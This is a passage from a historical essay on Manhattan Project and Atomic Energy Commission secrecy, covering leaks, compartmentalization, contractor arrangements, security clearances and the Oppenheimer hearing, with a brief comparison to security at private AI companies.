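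High turnover made it more useful to the Army to keep workers ignorant, because those who left took home whatever they had learned and informants could not follow them all. From August 1943 the Manhattan District interviewed workers who quit, were laid off or were fired. It tried to keep the good ones and find out why others were leaving. The District blamed its turnover on secrecy, isolation, poor housing and crowded transportation.

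Investigators also checked for sabotage whenever a fire or breakdown had no obvious cause. When the first large magnets at Y-12 failed, engineers took one apart and found that rust and dirt in the cooling oil were bridging gaps in the coils. At another Oak Ridge plant, someone drove nails through the covering of underground electric cables. The evidence pointed to disgruntled employees, but nobody found out who did it. The project confirmed no sabotage by enemy agents.

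### The record of leaks

The project leaked often. The Manhattan District's own history recorded more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or other leaks after September 1943, and corrective action in more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. It also counted about 100 suspected espionage cases and about 200 suspected sabotage cases. The government declassified the volume containing these figures in 2014, and the Federation of American Scientists summarized it in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*.

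Most leaks seem to have been accidental, and some suspected leaks turned out not to be leaks. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons comparing the energy in uranium-235 with the power of God. Investigators traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

A more serious leak, in late 1943, concerned Oak Ridge itself. Several Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft system as saying that the site was secretly making a weapon that might end the war. American newspapers had agreed to a voluntary censorship code, which since June had included a request not to mention atomic energy or uranium. The federal Office of Censorship got the article withdrawn before it spread widely.

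Punishment was usually mild, although Evans recalled posters threatening a $10,000 fine and jail. According to FAS, security officers usually reprimanded an employee who broke the rules, explained that the Espionage Act might apply and warned them not to do it again. The official history says that employees kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers.

Suspected spies faced worse. At the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, employees passed information to Communist Party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. After investigators identified the employees in 1943, the laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and assigned them to nonsensitive posts where it could watch them. A private employer could only have dismissed them.

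Aftergood points out that the internal history was wrong to conclude that quick action had kept spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. The 100 suspected cases were only the ones investigators had noticed, and investigators had missed the most damaging spies.

### George Koval

One of the people they missed was George Koval, an American-born agent of Soviet military intelligence. The Army chose him for technical training and in August 1944 sent him to Oak Ridge, where he became a health physics officer. He measured radiation levels throughout the site.

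According to FBI files cited in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, this gave him a top-secret clearance. Arnold Kramish, who worked in another Oak Ridge laboratory and often saw him, said that Koval was "one of the very few people who had access to the entire program". This is plausible for Oak Ridge, because somebody had to check for radiation wherever there was radioactive material, which meant crossing the boundaries that kept other workers apart. It would be an overstatement for the whole Manhattan Project, because a radiation officer in Tennessee had no reason to see the bomb's design.

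Over the following months Koval passed information about the Oak Ridge plants to a Soviet contact. In June 1945 the Army moved him to a secret laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, where he again worked as a health physics officer and could again move freely through the secret buildings. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History thinks this may have been his most damaging post, because Dayton was developing the polonium part that started the chain reaction in the implosion bomb.

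Koval's name became widely known only in 2007, when Russia honored him after his death. Al Slack, who also spied for the Soviets, worked at Oak Ridge too, according to Smith. Koval's case, unlike Huddleston's, shows a weakness of compartmentalization. Even a carefully divided plant needs a few people who can go everywhere, and a spy in one of those jobs can learn more than thousands of operators put together.

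### The arithmetic of large numbers

A calculation shows why keeping most workers ignorant mattered so much. Suppose each person who knows a secret has the same probability *p* of leaking it in any year, regardless of what the others do. One person then keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − *p*. For *N* people to keep quiet for *t* years, this has to happen *N* × *t* times, so the chance of no leak is (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

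If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking per year (*p*), the chance of no leak over three years (*t*) is about 97 percent among 100 people and about 22 percent among 5,000. Among 125,000 people, roughly the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, it is effectively zero, and the expected number of leaks is between 37 and 38.

Compartmentalization reduces the number of people who could leak something decisive (the relevant *N*), even if it makes no one more discreet. If Huddleston had told her whole town about the needles, a foreign government would have learned only that a factory in Tennessee had many meters. The project employed 125,000 people, but at most a few thousand could have leaked something decisive about the bomb's design.

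The project's record suggests that 1 in 10,000 was much too low for leaks in general. If employment averaged about 100,000 over two or three years, 1,500 cases amount to one for every 130 to 200 people each year, counting only the leaks that investigators heard about. The secret survived because most of these leaks revealed very little.

The rate was also high among people who did know something decisive. Los Alamos had at least four spies in a workforce of about 2,000 over roughly two years, or about one person in 1,000 each year. This estimate is rough, but a high rate makes sense because Soviet intelligence had far more reason to recruit a bomb physicist than a cubicle operator. So reducing *N* also concentrates a spy agency's efforts on the people who are left. The formula leaves this out because it uses the same *p* for everyone.

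In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (PLOS ONE, 2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used a similar model to argue that large conspiracies would soon come to light. He estimated the leak rate from three exposed scandals: the US National Security Agency's surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic science at the FBI. His lowest estimate was about 4 in a million per person per year. The journal later published a correction to the paper.

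With that rate, the simple formula gives 125,000 people about a 22 percent chance of going three years without a leak, instead of practically none. The result depends heavily on the rate, which nobody knows well. Grimes's method has two flaws that bias the estimate in opposite directions. All three of his secrets came out, so his sample leaves out secrets that were kept and makes people look more likely to leak than they are. But for the surveillance program, he counted the agency's whole staff of about 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about it, which makes those who did know look less likely to leak. Running the same calculation on the Manhattan Project's payroll would repeat the second mistake on a much larger scale.

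The assumption that people leak independently is also weak. Coworkers share a mood, live through the same war and sometimes belong to the same political party. The Berkeley leaks came through a network of communists who knew one another, and David Greenglass spied with his relatives.

Suppose conditions at a workplace make *p* either zero or 1 in 5,000, with equal odds. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of no leak among 5,000 people over three years rises from 22 percent to about 52 percent, because nobody leaks when *p* is zero. If *p* is 1 in 5,000, several people probably leak. The simple formula correctly shows that risk rises with the number of people, but its percentages shouldn't be taken literally.

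Compartmentalization made a large secret workforce possible. It also worked under a private employer, since Huddleston and Evans worked for Tennessee Eastman. But it required work that managers could split into steps simple enough for people to do without understanding them. Turning a knob met that requirement much better than research did.

### What it cost

Leo Szilard blamed compartmentalization for a delay of 18 months. That seems too long. By his own account, less than a year passed between when Americans should have seen that a uranium-235 bomb was possible and when the British told Washington that it was. His figure works only if it includes the time Washington then took to act.

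Szilard also complained that compartmentalization wasn't very successful because important matters gradually leaked through anyway. The more that leaked, the less delay compartmentalization can have caused. His example also comes from before the Army took over, so it is evidence against separating researchers from one another, not against keeping plant operators uninformed.

Other critics were more moderate. In December 1942 Arthur Compton suggested letting more responsible people work without the restrictions. James Franck, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, said in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* quotes the secretary of the wartime research committee, who wrote that even programs that ought to run independently can have parts in common,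 and that sharing information about those parts would save time and manpower.

Thermal diffusion, for example, puts a uranium compound between a hot wall and a cold one. The lighter form collects near the hot wall and rises, so operators can draw off slightly enriched uranium at the top. Philip Abelson, a co-discoverer of neptunium, developed the method for the Navy, which Roosevelt had largely kept out of the bomb project.

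The method was a poor way to make bomb material on its own, but it could supply Y-12 with slightly enriched uranium, which would let each calutron produce more. Oppenheimer pointed this out to Groves in the spring of 1944. Groves approved a plant at Oak Ridge that June, and it began operating within months.

Compartmentalization only partly explains the delay. Groves had known about Abelson's work since 1942, but his advisers had doubted that the process was practical. Rivalry between the Army and the Navy also contributed. Still, most of the people best placed to see how the separation methods could be combined did not have the Navy's results. Until Oppenheimer looked at those results, the project had largely treated its methods of separating uranium as competitors.

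The workers' ignorance could also be dangerous. Water slows neutrons, so uranium-235 dissolved in water can start a chain reaction with far less material than a bomb needs. The reaction would release a burst of radiation that could kill people nearby, though it would not explode like a bomb. In a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*, Richard Feynman said his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. The workers planned to handle enriched uranium the same way.

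Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the plant. He found that the people storing the material didn't know about the danger, and he told the officers in charge that they could not run the plant safely unless the staff understood how neutrons behaved. The officers agreed to let him explain it. Feynman was telling the story 30 years later, partly for laughs, and he may have exaggerated the danger. But he was right to object to the rule. An operator watching a needle could call a supervisor when it moved too far, but workers storing uranium solution had no such warning and needed to know why two containers that were safe apart might be dangerous side by side.

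## Company and university employees under government contract

Companies and universities employed the great majority of people in the American nuclear program, both during the war and after it. The women at Y-12, for example, worked for Tennessee Eastman rather than the Army.

According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the Manhattan Project was the first time American secrecy rules covered many employees of private corporations, colleges and universities. DuPont built and ran Hanford, and Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant. The University of California held the contract to operate Los Alamos, so the civilian scientists inside the Army's fence worked for a university.

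In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency, took over the program from the Army. In its first report to Congress, the AEC (1947) stated that just before the transfer the Manhattan District directly employed more than 5,000 people, including soldiers, and the contractors that ran its installations employed more than 50,000. The AEC's count is well above the District's own year-end count of about 41,000, so the two probably covered different groups. But contractors had about ten employees for each government employee, so the difference hardly matters here.

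The ratio stayed much the same as the program grew. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Ninth Semiannual Report* (1951) reported about 65,000 contractor employees. Between 35,000 and 40,000 of them worked outside construction, mostly in plants and laboratories. In June 1951 the AEC itself had 5,646 full-time civilian employees, about 8 percent of the combined workforce.

The weapons laboratories still work this way. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, had fewer than 2,000 federal employees in 2025, while its contractors had roughly 60,000. Triad National Security, which runs Los Alamos, is a company formed by the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research organization Battelle.

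### How the contracts worked

In 1947 the AEC decided against putting the workers on its own payroll because it thought that replacing experienced companies with government staff might interrupt or even stop production. It later considered running new projects directly several times, but each time concluded that a company would do the job faster and more efficiently.

The AEC usually advertised construction work and took the lowest responsible bid, even for many buildings in restricted areas. It couldn't do this for a secret plant that it needed quickly, because construction had to begin before the design was finished and nobody could name a firm price. So a board at the local AEC office screened possible contractors, in one case using brochures from as many as 140 firms. Representatives of shortlisted firms needed clearance before the AEC would describe the plant to them.

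Once a plant was running, the government owned both the plant and what it made. The AEC advanced money into a special bank account, from which the company paid its workers and suppliers. Each month the company sent the AEC financial statements, much as a branch office would to its headquarters.

Some companies also received a fixed fee, but universities running laboratories generally did not. The AEC prohibited fees set as a percentage of costs, which would have rewarded contractors for spending more. During the war, DuPont had agreed to run Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee.

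The AEC set production goals and security rules, decided who could have a clearance, and kept its own security staff at every installation that needed protection. The company hired the workers, set their pay within broad limits and supervised them. A clause carried over from wartime contracts made all work subject to the approval of the AEC official in charge of the contract. The agency therefore had the right to direct almost anything, but it often left contractors a good deal of freedom. In 1947 an advisory board warned that the AEC was buying management from its contractors and would waste money if it also approved individual salaries and promotions.

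A single contract with General Electric at Hanford covered the plutonium plant, construction, research and the town of Richland, where 22,000 people lived. The company ran the town's houses, shops and buses.

Security rules also covered people who never went to a nuclear site. Architects and engineers often worked on secret plants from their firms' home offices. The AEC had to clear those who saw secret information and make sure the offices stored the plans safely.

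The rules for basic research at universities depended on what a project might discover. If the AEC saw essentially no chance that it would produce secret nuclear data, nobody needed clearance. If there was even a very small chance, the senior scientist needed clearance and had to report any result that might be secret. If a project was certain to involve secrets, everyone investigating the problem needed clearance.

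### Government employees in all but name?

The history of these workers' unions suggests that they differed from government employees in more than name, despite so much government control.

During the war the Army feared that public hearings would reveal secrets, so it persuaded the National Labor Relations Board, which supervises union elections, to hold back petitions filed by workers at the project's plants. In 1946 the Army decided to let unions into Oak Ridge, but not into most other sites. The board held secret hearings with company and union representatives who had security clearance, and published only a description of which workers would vote together. Workers at the gaseous diffusion plant and the Oak Ridge laboratory chose unions from rival national federations, while workers at Y-12 voted against having a union.

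The AEC lifted its ban on unions at other sites in September 1948. Workers at the Oak Ridge laboratory had already threatened to strike. The government obtained a court order that kept conditions unchanged for 80 days, but the workers then voted overwhelmingly to reject the company's offer. The AEC's chairman told national union leaders that the agency intended to keep the laboratory running, and they then persuaded the local union not to strike.

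President Truman appointed a commission to find a better way to settle such disputes. It proposed that companies and unions bargain over wages and hours as usual, and that a three-member panel step in when a dispute threatened essential work. The AEC kept final authority over security, which the commission said was not a matter for bargaining. In its first 18 months the panel handled 20 disputes, and only three minor stoppages involved workers who operated nuclear facilities.

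Contractor employees could bargain with their employer over pay but had no say over secrecy. They had to follow much the same secrecy rules as people the government paid directly.

### What the state controlled instead

In wartime, the government's power over the labor market was more useful than employing the workers directly would have been. Public employment offices sent suitable applicants to the Manhattan Project before offering them other jobs. Employers could refuse a release certificate to a worker who left while still needed, which in principle kept that person out of other work for 60 days. The Manhattan District's personnel history describes a program in which the government made other employers release machinists and toolmakers, even when those employers were doing urgent war work.

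The District had its own organization for dealing with the draft. A deferment let a young scientist or engineer stay in a civilian job, and if he lost it, he could be drafted. The Army could then choose where he served, as the Berkeley cases showed.

These powers had limits. The rules on changing jobs did not stop the high turnover at Oak Ridge. Some scientists demanded higher salaries than the District thought justified, and it agreed because it could not succeed without them.

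Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, was largely right that secrecy could shield the project's leaders from outside interference only in wartime. In 1944 only a few congressional leaders knew what they were funding. By 1950 the AEC was publishing two reports a year and giving secret ones to a congressional committee, and Congress's auditors had staff at every major site. The AEC also published a balance sheet, though it left out its stocks of weapons and the materials for making them.

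Technical secrecy continued in peacetime, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it a legal basis that did not depend on wartime powers. Under the Act, the government owned all fissionable material, meaning uranium-235, plutonium and anything else usable as the explosive core of a bomb. It was also the exclusive owner of every facility for producing that material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

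The Act ended private patents on inventions useful only for producing this material or for making atomic weapons, and required the government to compensate people who already held them. A company that made such an invention at Hanford or Oak Ridge could not use a patent to build a private business around it. Publishing a patent would also have revealed how the invention worked.

Private companies could still mine uranium, but the AEC was the main buyer. From 1949 it guaranteed minimum prices for certain ores from the Colorado Plateau to encourage mining. Other companies processed uranium that the AEC already owned, and the AEC usually renegotiated their prices every quarter after inspecting their books. Its rules on production equipment covered even mass spectrometers, large vacuum pumps and many radiation detectors, because these could be important parts of a plant for making bomb material.

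Government ownership also let officials change contractors without moving the secrets. DuPont was determined to leave Hanford after the war, and General Electric took over in 1946. The reactors, the plutonium and the classified files still belonged to the government. DuPont returned to the program in 1950 to design, build and run a new site for the AEC on the Savannah River in South Carolina.

### A stolen design still needed a factory

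Controlling plants and materials gave the government a second defense if secrecy failed. Someone who stole the design of a bomb still had to make uranium-235 or plutonium, which was by far the larger job.

The gaseous diffusion plant that the AEC planned in Kentucky in 1950 shows the scale of the atomic energy program. The plant would need about 10,000 construction workers at the peak and 1,600 people to operate it. It would also need so much electricity that five utility companies formed a new company to build a large power plant for half the supply, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, agreed to provide the other half. From 1940 to June 1951, the US government spent about $4.9 billion on atomic energy.

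No individual or ordinary company could have done this in secret, but a government could. A stolen design could save it time, as Klaus Fuchs's information did for the Soviet Union. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors, and they tested their first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American ownership of American plants could not stop another government from building its own, and could only ensure that stolen information was not enough by itself to make a bomb.

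Material was also easier to track than information. Contractors kept inventories that let the AEC check each month how much uranium and plutonium had entered a process, how much had left and how much remained. Stealing a significant amount would probably leave a gap in these accounts, while copying a drawing would not.

### What a private company would lack

A company that develops advanced AI with its investors' money can divide its work, restrict access to documents and dismiss people who break the rules, as Tennessee Eastman could. It has a stronger commercial reason to do so, because it owns the secrets and losing them could help a competitor. But it lacks much of the outside support for secrecy that Tennessee Eastman had.

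The AEC reimbursed its major contractors for the cost of security, including the resulting delays, and covered special risks of the work. A company without such a contract has to get that money from its investors or by charging customers more, and it may lose business to rivals that spend less on security and move faster. Union Carbide did not face this problem at Oak Ridge, because no other American company could open a competing uranium plant.

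The plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge also did not have to win customers. Everything they made went to the government, which decided what the public could know about it. A private company has to demonstrate its products and let customers use them, which reveals that the products work and much of what they can do, even if the company keeps its methods secret.

The AEC could also send one contractor's discovery to another contractor it would help. In 1947 it distributed 3,000 classified reports within the program, with an average of 50 copies of each. Competing companies have good reasons not to share their discoveries, even when sharing would prevent wasted work or a dangerous mistake. A company may also lose a secret when an employee moves to a competitor, whereas someone who moved from DuPont to General Electric at Hanford took the secret to an employer under the same government rules.

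Control over material is the hardest thing to replace for AI. A spy with the plans for the plutonium bomb still had no plutonium, but anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, has the finished product. Running a large model takes expensive computers, but those are for sale and many organizations already own them.

A government could require some of the missing protections by writing security rules into its contracts for AI systems. A company would be more likely to accept these rules if much of its business came from the government. The AEC's contractors could refuse the work, but they had no other legal customer for plutonium.

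## Security clearances, from Army vetting to the Q clearance

Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratories at Chicago and Los Alamos, both had trouble getting clearance. Each worked on the bomb because a senior official decided that the country needed him badly enough to take the risk.

In early 1942, before the Army took over the project, the Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed petitions that it thought showed radical politics. Vannevar Bush, who then headed the civilian agency in charge of uranium research, overruled the Navy in a letter of February 28. According to Wellerstein, Bush argued that this research had a "special status" because it was unusually important and because the government could not keep it as secret as it would have liked, since the press and scientific journals had already speculated about it. If a scientist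 who might be a security risk already knew the subject, Bush reasoned, it might be safer to bring him in, swear him to secrecy and watch him.

In this letter, Bush suggested eventually bringing in nearly every physicist who knew the subject, though he added that the time for this had "certainly not arrived". Vetting normally protects a secret by keeping untrusted people away from it. Bush saw that this works badly when those people already know part of the secret, because turning them away leaves them free to talk.

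General Groves chose Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos in February 1943, when Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, project leaders knew that he had given money to communist-supported causes and that his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former communists. On June 29, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Pash also proposed using bodyguards to watch him.

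Pash thought the Army could replace Oppenheimer or train a deputy to take over. But he recommended warning Oppenheimer in person that the government knew about his associations and would tolerate no leaks. Pash expected him to cooperate to protect his reputation and the honor he would win if the bomb worked.

In July Groves ordered the clearance "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer", whom he called "absolutely essential to the project". He later wrote that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. That was probably true, because a security office would be blamed for letting in a spy, while Groves was also responsible for finishing the bomb on time.

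Most people got a routine check. Investigators looked further if it turned up something worrying or too little information, as could happen with scientists recently arrived from Axis-controlled countries. Trained people were scarce, so project leaders weighed the risk each person posed against what they could contribute.

The security failures came from ordinary vetting. None of the four known spies at Los Alamos is known to have needed an override, and nobody has shown that Compton or Oppenheimer gave away secrets.

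### How a clearance works

The AEC created the Q clearance for people who needed nuclear secrets classed as Restricted Data. *How many people have Q Clearance?* (Wellerstein, 2021) traces the name to a wartime form, the Personnel Security Questionnaire. The AEC used the form's initials for its levels of access: P for people who did not need Restricted Data, S for frequent visitors who might be near it, and Q for those who needed to see it.

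The process starts when an employer decides a job requires access. The applicant fills out a long questionnaire, and investigators check the answers against government records and interview people who know the applicant. By the 1970s, the investigation for a Q clearance covered the previous 15 years, according to Wulf's *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (1976). The FBI investigated all AEC employees and the contractor employees with the most sensitive jobs. The Civil Service Commission, the government's personnel agency, could handle other cases.

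An official then decides whether to clear the applicant. The AEC's written rules told officials to consider favorable as well as unfavorable information, and to balance any risk against "the cost to the program of not having his services", a trade-off Groves had already made during the war.

Before seeing anything secret, a new clearance holder attends a briefing and signs a nondisclosure agreement. A Q clearance covered every level of classified information, so someone who moved to more secret work needed no new investigation, though the need-to-know rule still applied. Until recently, holders went through a new investigation every five years.

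An agency can suspend a clearance when it has doubts about the holder, who can then ask for a hearing. It can also withdraw a clearance when the holder's job no longer requires it. Mark Jensen, who worked at Hanford for 38 years, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that virtually everyone at his reactor eventually got a Q clearance, but that probably 95 percent of them never saw anything classified. After plutonium production stopped in 1987, managers downgraded many clearances, and Jensen eventually lost his. His percentage is a guess, but it suggests that the number of clearances can overstate the number of people who know secrets.

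### How the standard changed

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, nobody could see Restricted Data until the FBI had reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty". The AEC then had to determine that access would not endanger the country's defense or security. These requirements covered contractors' employees as well as government staff.

The Act did not specify how much doubt about a person was disqualifying. For federal employees in general, presidents set that standard by executive order, and they made it harder to meet over time. President Truman's order of March 1947 let agencies refuse or dismiss someone if there were "reasonable grounds" for believing the person disloyal. Officials took this to require a finding of disloyalty, so in 1951 Truman changed the test to "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty. In April 1953 President Eisenhower replaced Truman's program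 with Executive Order 10450, which required that a person's employment be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security".

Suppose investigators found only that an engineer had attended a few communist meetings ten years earlier. The government would have had trouble proving disloyalty under the 1947 test. The 1953 test instead required an official to vouch that employing the engineer was clearly safe, and the official could avoid blame by refusing.

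Besides loyalty, Eisenhower's order covered dishonesty, heavy drinking, drug addiction, some mental illnesses, "sexual perversion" and anything that might expose a person to pressure. Wulf, who was an AEC security officer, notes that the agency's criteria treated homosexuals as security risks because someone might blackmail them, but did not mention married adulterers. She doubts that anyone knew whether a heavy drinker who always locked the safe was a greater risk than a blameless person who forgot to. Night patrols at wartime Los Alamos had found that people often forgot.

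Few people lost their jobs for disloyalty. In 1942 a government committee reported that investigations of several thousand complaints about federal employees had led to 36 dismissals. It called the results "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended".

Truman's program produced more refusals, but still not many. From 1947 to 1953, loyalty boards received investigators' reports on 26,236 people. The government dismissed or refused to hire 560 of them on loyalty grounds, about 2 percent. Another 6,828 applicants withdrew, and the Army handled 569 cases under separate laws. The other 18,279 people had been approved or were still waiting for a decision when the program ended.

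These figures cover the whole federal civil service, so they do not show how many people the AEC refused. Counting only refusals seems to understate the effect of vetting, since 12 people withdrew for each one the government rejected on loyalty grounds. Some of them probably feared what investigators would find, and others may have taken another job.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

By 1953 Oppenheimer was a part-time consultant to the AEC, which had just renewed his contract for another year. He had chaired its main scientific advisory committee until 1952. He had shown little enthusiasm for a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon that gets part of its energy from fusing light atoms.

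Lewis Strauss, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, became the AEC's chairman in July 1953. Within a week, the AEC began arranging to remove its classified papers from Oppenheimer's office in Princeton. In November, William Borden, a former staff director of Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. On December 23, Kenneth Nichols, Groves's wartime deputy and now the AEC's general manager, notified Oppenheimer of the charges and suspended his clearance.

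A three-member board heard witnesses in April and May 1954. According to Wulf, the hearing centered on Oppenheimer's communist associations and on whether his attitude toward the hydrogen bomb had harmed the country. The board's majority did not question his loyalty but found that he had shown poor judgment in keeping up some of those associations. The third member strongly dissented.

In June most of the AEC's commissioners voted against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, holding that he had "defaulted not once but many times" on his obligations. Henry Smyth, who had written the official account of the wartime project, dissented. Two weeks before announcing the decision, the AEC gave the press nearly a thousand pages of testimony, although the board's chairman had promised to keep it confidential.

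Wulf presents the Oppenheimer case as an example of officials using a security proceeding to settle a dispute over military policy, which is largely right. Oppenheimer's opinion of a weapon had little to do with whether he would reveal how to build it, and Groves had known about most of his communist associations when he cleared him in 1943. By 1954 the standard was stricter and the country no longer needed Oppenheimer to run a laboratory.

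The case also involved a real security issue. In August 1943, a month after Groves cleared him, Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend was acting as a go-between for Soviet officials and employees of the Berkeley laboratory. He refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to. An official could reasonably have held that against him. But his consulting contract was about to run out, so the AEC could have stopped asking for his advice without a hearing. After the hearing, other advisers could see that they might lose their clearances for opposing a weapon.

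The AEC gave Oppenheimer its highest honor, the Enrico Fermi Award, in 1963. The Department of Energy vacated the 1954 decision in December 2022 because the AEC had broken its own rules. Wellerstein summed up the outcome on his blog, *Restricted Data*, as "Vacated but not Vindicated".

### The right to confront an accuser

Oppenheimer at least had a public reputation and well-known lawyers. William Greene, an engineer at a private company, lost his clearance because the Defense Department had information that he had associated with communists, and he could not question the people who supplied it.

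In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Supreme Court ruled in his favor because neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorized the department to deny contractor employees the right to confront and cross-examine witnesses. The Court did not decide whether they could authorize this. The AEC then issued new rules that let employees and applicants confront their accusers, with very limited exceptions. According to Wulf, the AEC was the first government agency to grant this right.

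The ruling still gives contractor employees an advantage. Before the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) can deny or revoke a contractor employee's clearance, lawyers in an independent office review the case. The office's director, Perry Russell-Hunter, said in March 2026 that the department was trying to extend the same protections to soldiers and its own civilian staff, according to NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on security in private industry. Over the previous year, the office had reviewed 1,024 statements of the government's reasons and rejected 90 of them, about one in eleven, as factually or legally wrong.

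### Clearances today

A Q clearance is roughly equivalent to Top Secret. In April 2021, 92,177 people held one, according to figures Wellerstein obtained from the Department of Energy. That is a small share of all clearances. In 2019, 4.2 million people were eligible to see classified information, 1.3 million of them at the Top Secret level, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022).

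In the year to March 2026, the federal government handled about 142,000 new background investigations at the highest level and 399,000 at the middle level, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. Both levels also cover some people in positions of trust who do not handle secrets.

Waits for clearances are long, though they have recently become shorter. In the spring of 2026, new investigations at the highest level took an average of 82 days, against a goal of 45, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The whole process, including the decision, took about 148 days in the first three months of the year, against a target of 75. That figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. Counting every case, the agency that handles most clearances gave an average of 243 days for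 Top Secret, ClearanceJobs reported. GAO, Congress's auditing office, found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance had grown consistently from fiscal year 2022 to 2025.

The Department of Energy, which runs its own clearance program, took an average of 96 days to process a new Secret-level clearance and 239 days for a Top Secret reinvestigation in early 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). Most holders do not go through such a reinvestigation. An official explained at the March 2026 meeting that the department now reinvestigates people only when it cannot resolve an automated alert or something they reported about themselves.

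The investigation for a Q clearance cost $5,596 in 2019. At that price, investigating everyone who held a Q clearance in 2021 would cost about $516 million. Delays can also be expensive. The Air Force tried a faster way of approving people for access to especially sensitive intelligence, a step that comes after the clearance. A Department of War official told NISPPAC that the new method cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent and let contractors bill about $100 million a year for work they otherwise could not have billed.

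Clearances are generally limited to US citizens under Executive Order 12968, one of the rules listed in the Department of Energy's *Departmental Personnel Security*. An agency can give a noncitizen with special expertise limited access for a particular project, but not a full clearance.

A strict citizenship rule would have hurt the Manhattan Project. Enrico Fermi did not become an American citizen until 1944, well after he built the first reactor. The rule might have kept out Klaus Fuchs, although he came with an allied government's mission. It would not have stopped Theodore Hall, David Greenglass or Oscar Seborer, who were all Americans.

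The biggest recent change is continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records and alert officials when something new appears. By June 2026 it had reached 78 percent of the people it is meant to cover, and that month the main investigating agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Under the old system, someone who ran into serious trouble a month after an investigation might not have faced another for nearly five years. But continuous vetting can only detect events that leave a record, and Fuchs's meetings with his courier left none. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

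### What vetting catches and misses

About 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, according to Russell-Hunter. Spies are so rare that even a good system would approve nearly everyone, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that the vetting is lax.

Suppose that 100,000 people apply and 100 of them would become spies. If investigators stop half of the spies and wrongly reject 2 percent of everyone else, they reject 1,998 honest people, or about 40 for each spy stopped, and 50 spies still get through. These numbers are invented, but in real vetting too, a stricter standard would stop more spies and reject more honest people. An employer can accept losing honest applicants if someone else can do the job, but Groves did not think anyone else could do Oppenheimer's job.

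Investigators are good at finding what people have already done, such as committing crimes or lying on the questionnaire. A careful investigation could have uncovered the communist pasts of Fuchs and Greenglass. Hall, just out of Harvard, had much less of a past to examine.

But the evidence against Fuchs and Greenglass was the same kind that investigators had against Oppenheimer. Rejecting everyone with communist associations would have kept out both spies, but also Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director. The Navy's even broader test would have kept out Compton as well. Associations justified a closer look, but they could not show which of these men would spy.

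Vetting can cover a large workforce, including people outside government. The government has cleared millions of people, many of them employees of private companies, as most people in the nuclear program always were. Each additional person adds cost and another chance of a mistake. Both government and private employees have leaked secrets. Greenglass was a soldier, and Edward Snowden, who gave journalists files on the National Security Agency's surveillance in 2013, worked for a contractor.

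Companies must also meet requirements before their employees can do secret work on company premises. They must disclose foreign ownership and influence, and report significant changes within 30 days. Contractors told NISPPAC that getting approval for a secure facility still took 12 to 18 months. To help small firms and universities, Congress has set up a pilot program that lets them do secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own.

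The state's role as investigator is harder to replace. A company can check court records and call references, but it cannot search FBI or military intelligence files. It also has much less power over people it turns away, who can usually work for a competitor. Greene could not move to a competitor after he lost his clearance, because other employers in his field also needed engineers who could work on secret projects.

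## Restricted Data and the criminal penalties of the Atomic Energy Act

People who lose a clearance still know what they learned with it. Criminal law can punish them for passing it on, and can also punish people who never had a clearance. For nuclear secrets, the main penalties come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its replacement, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, these are the only US statutes that have ever set up a program to restrict the spread of information.

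### Why Congress wanted a new law

The Espionage Act of 1917 already made it a crime to pass on national defense information in order to harm the United States or help a foreign country. In 1946 many in Congress thought this law was too weak for atomic energy. News early that year of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada added to their worry.

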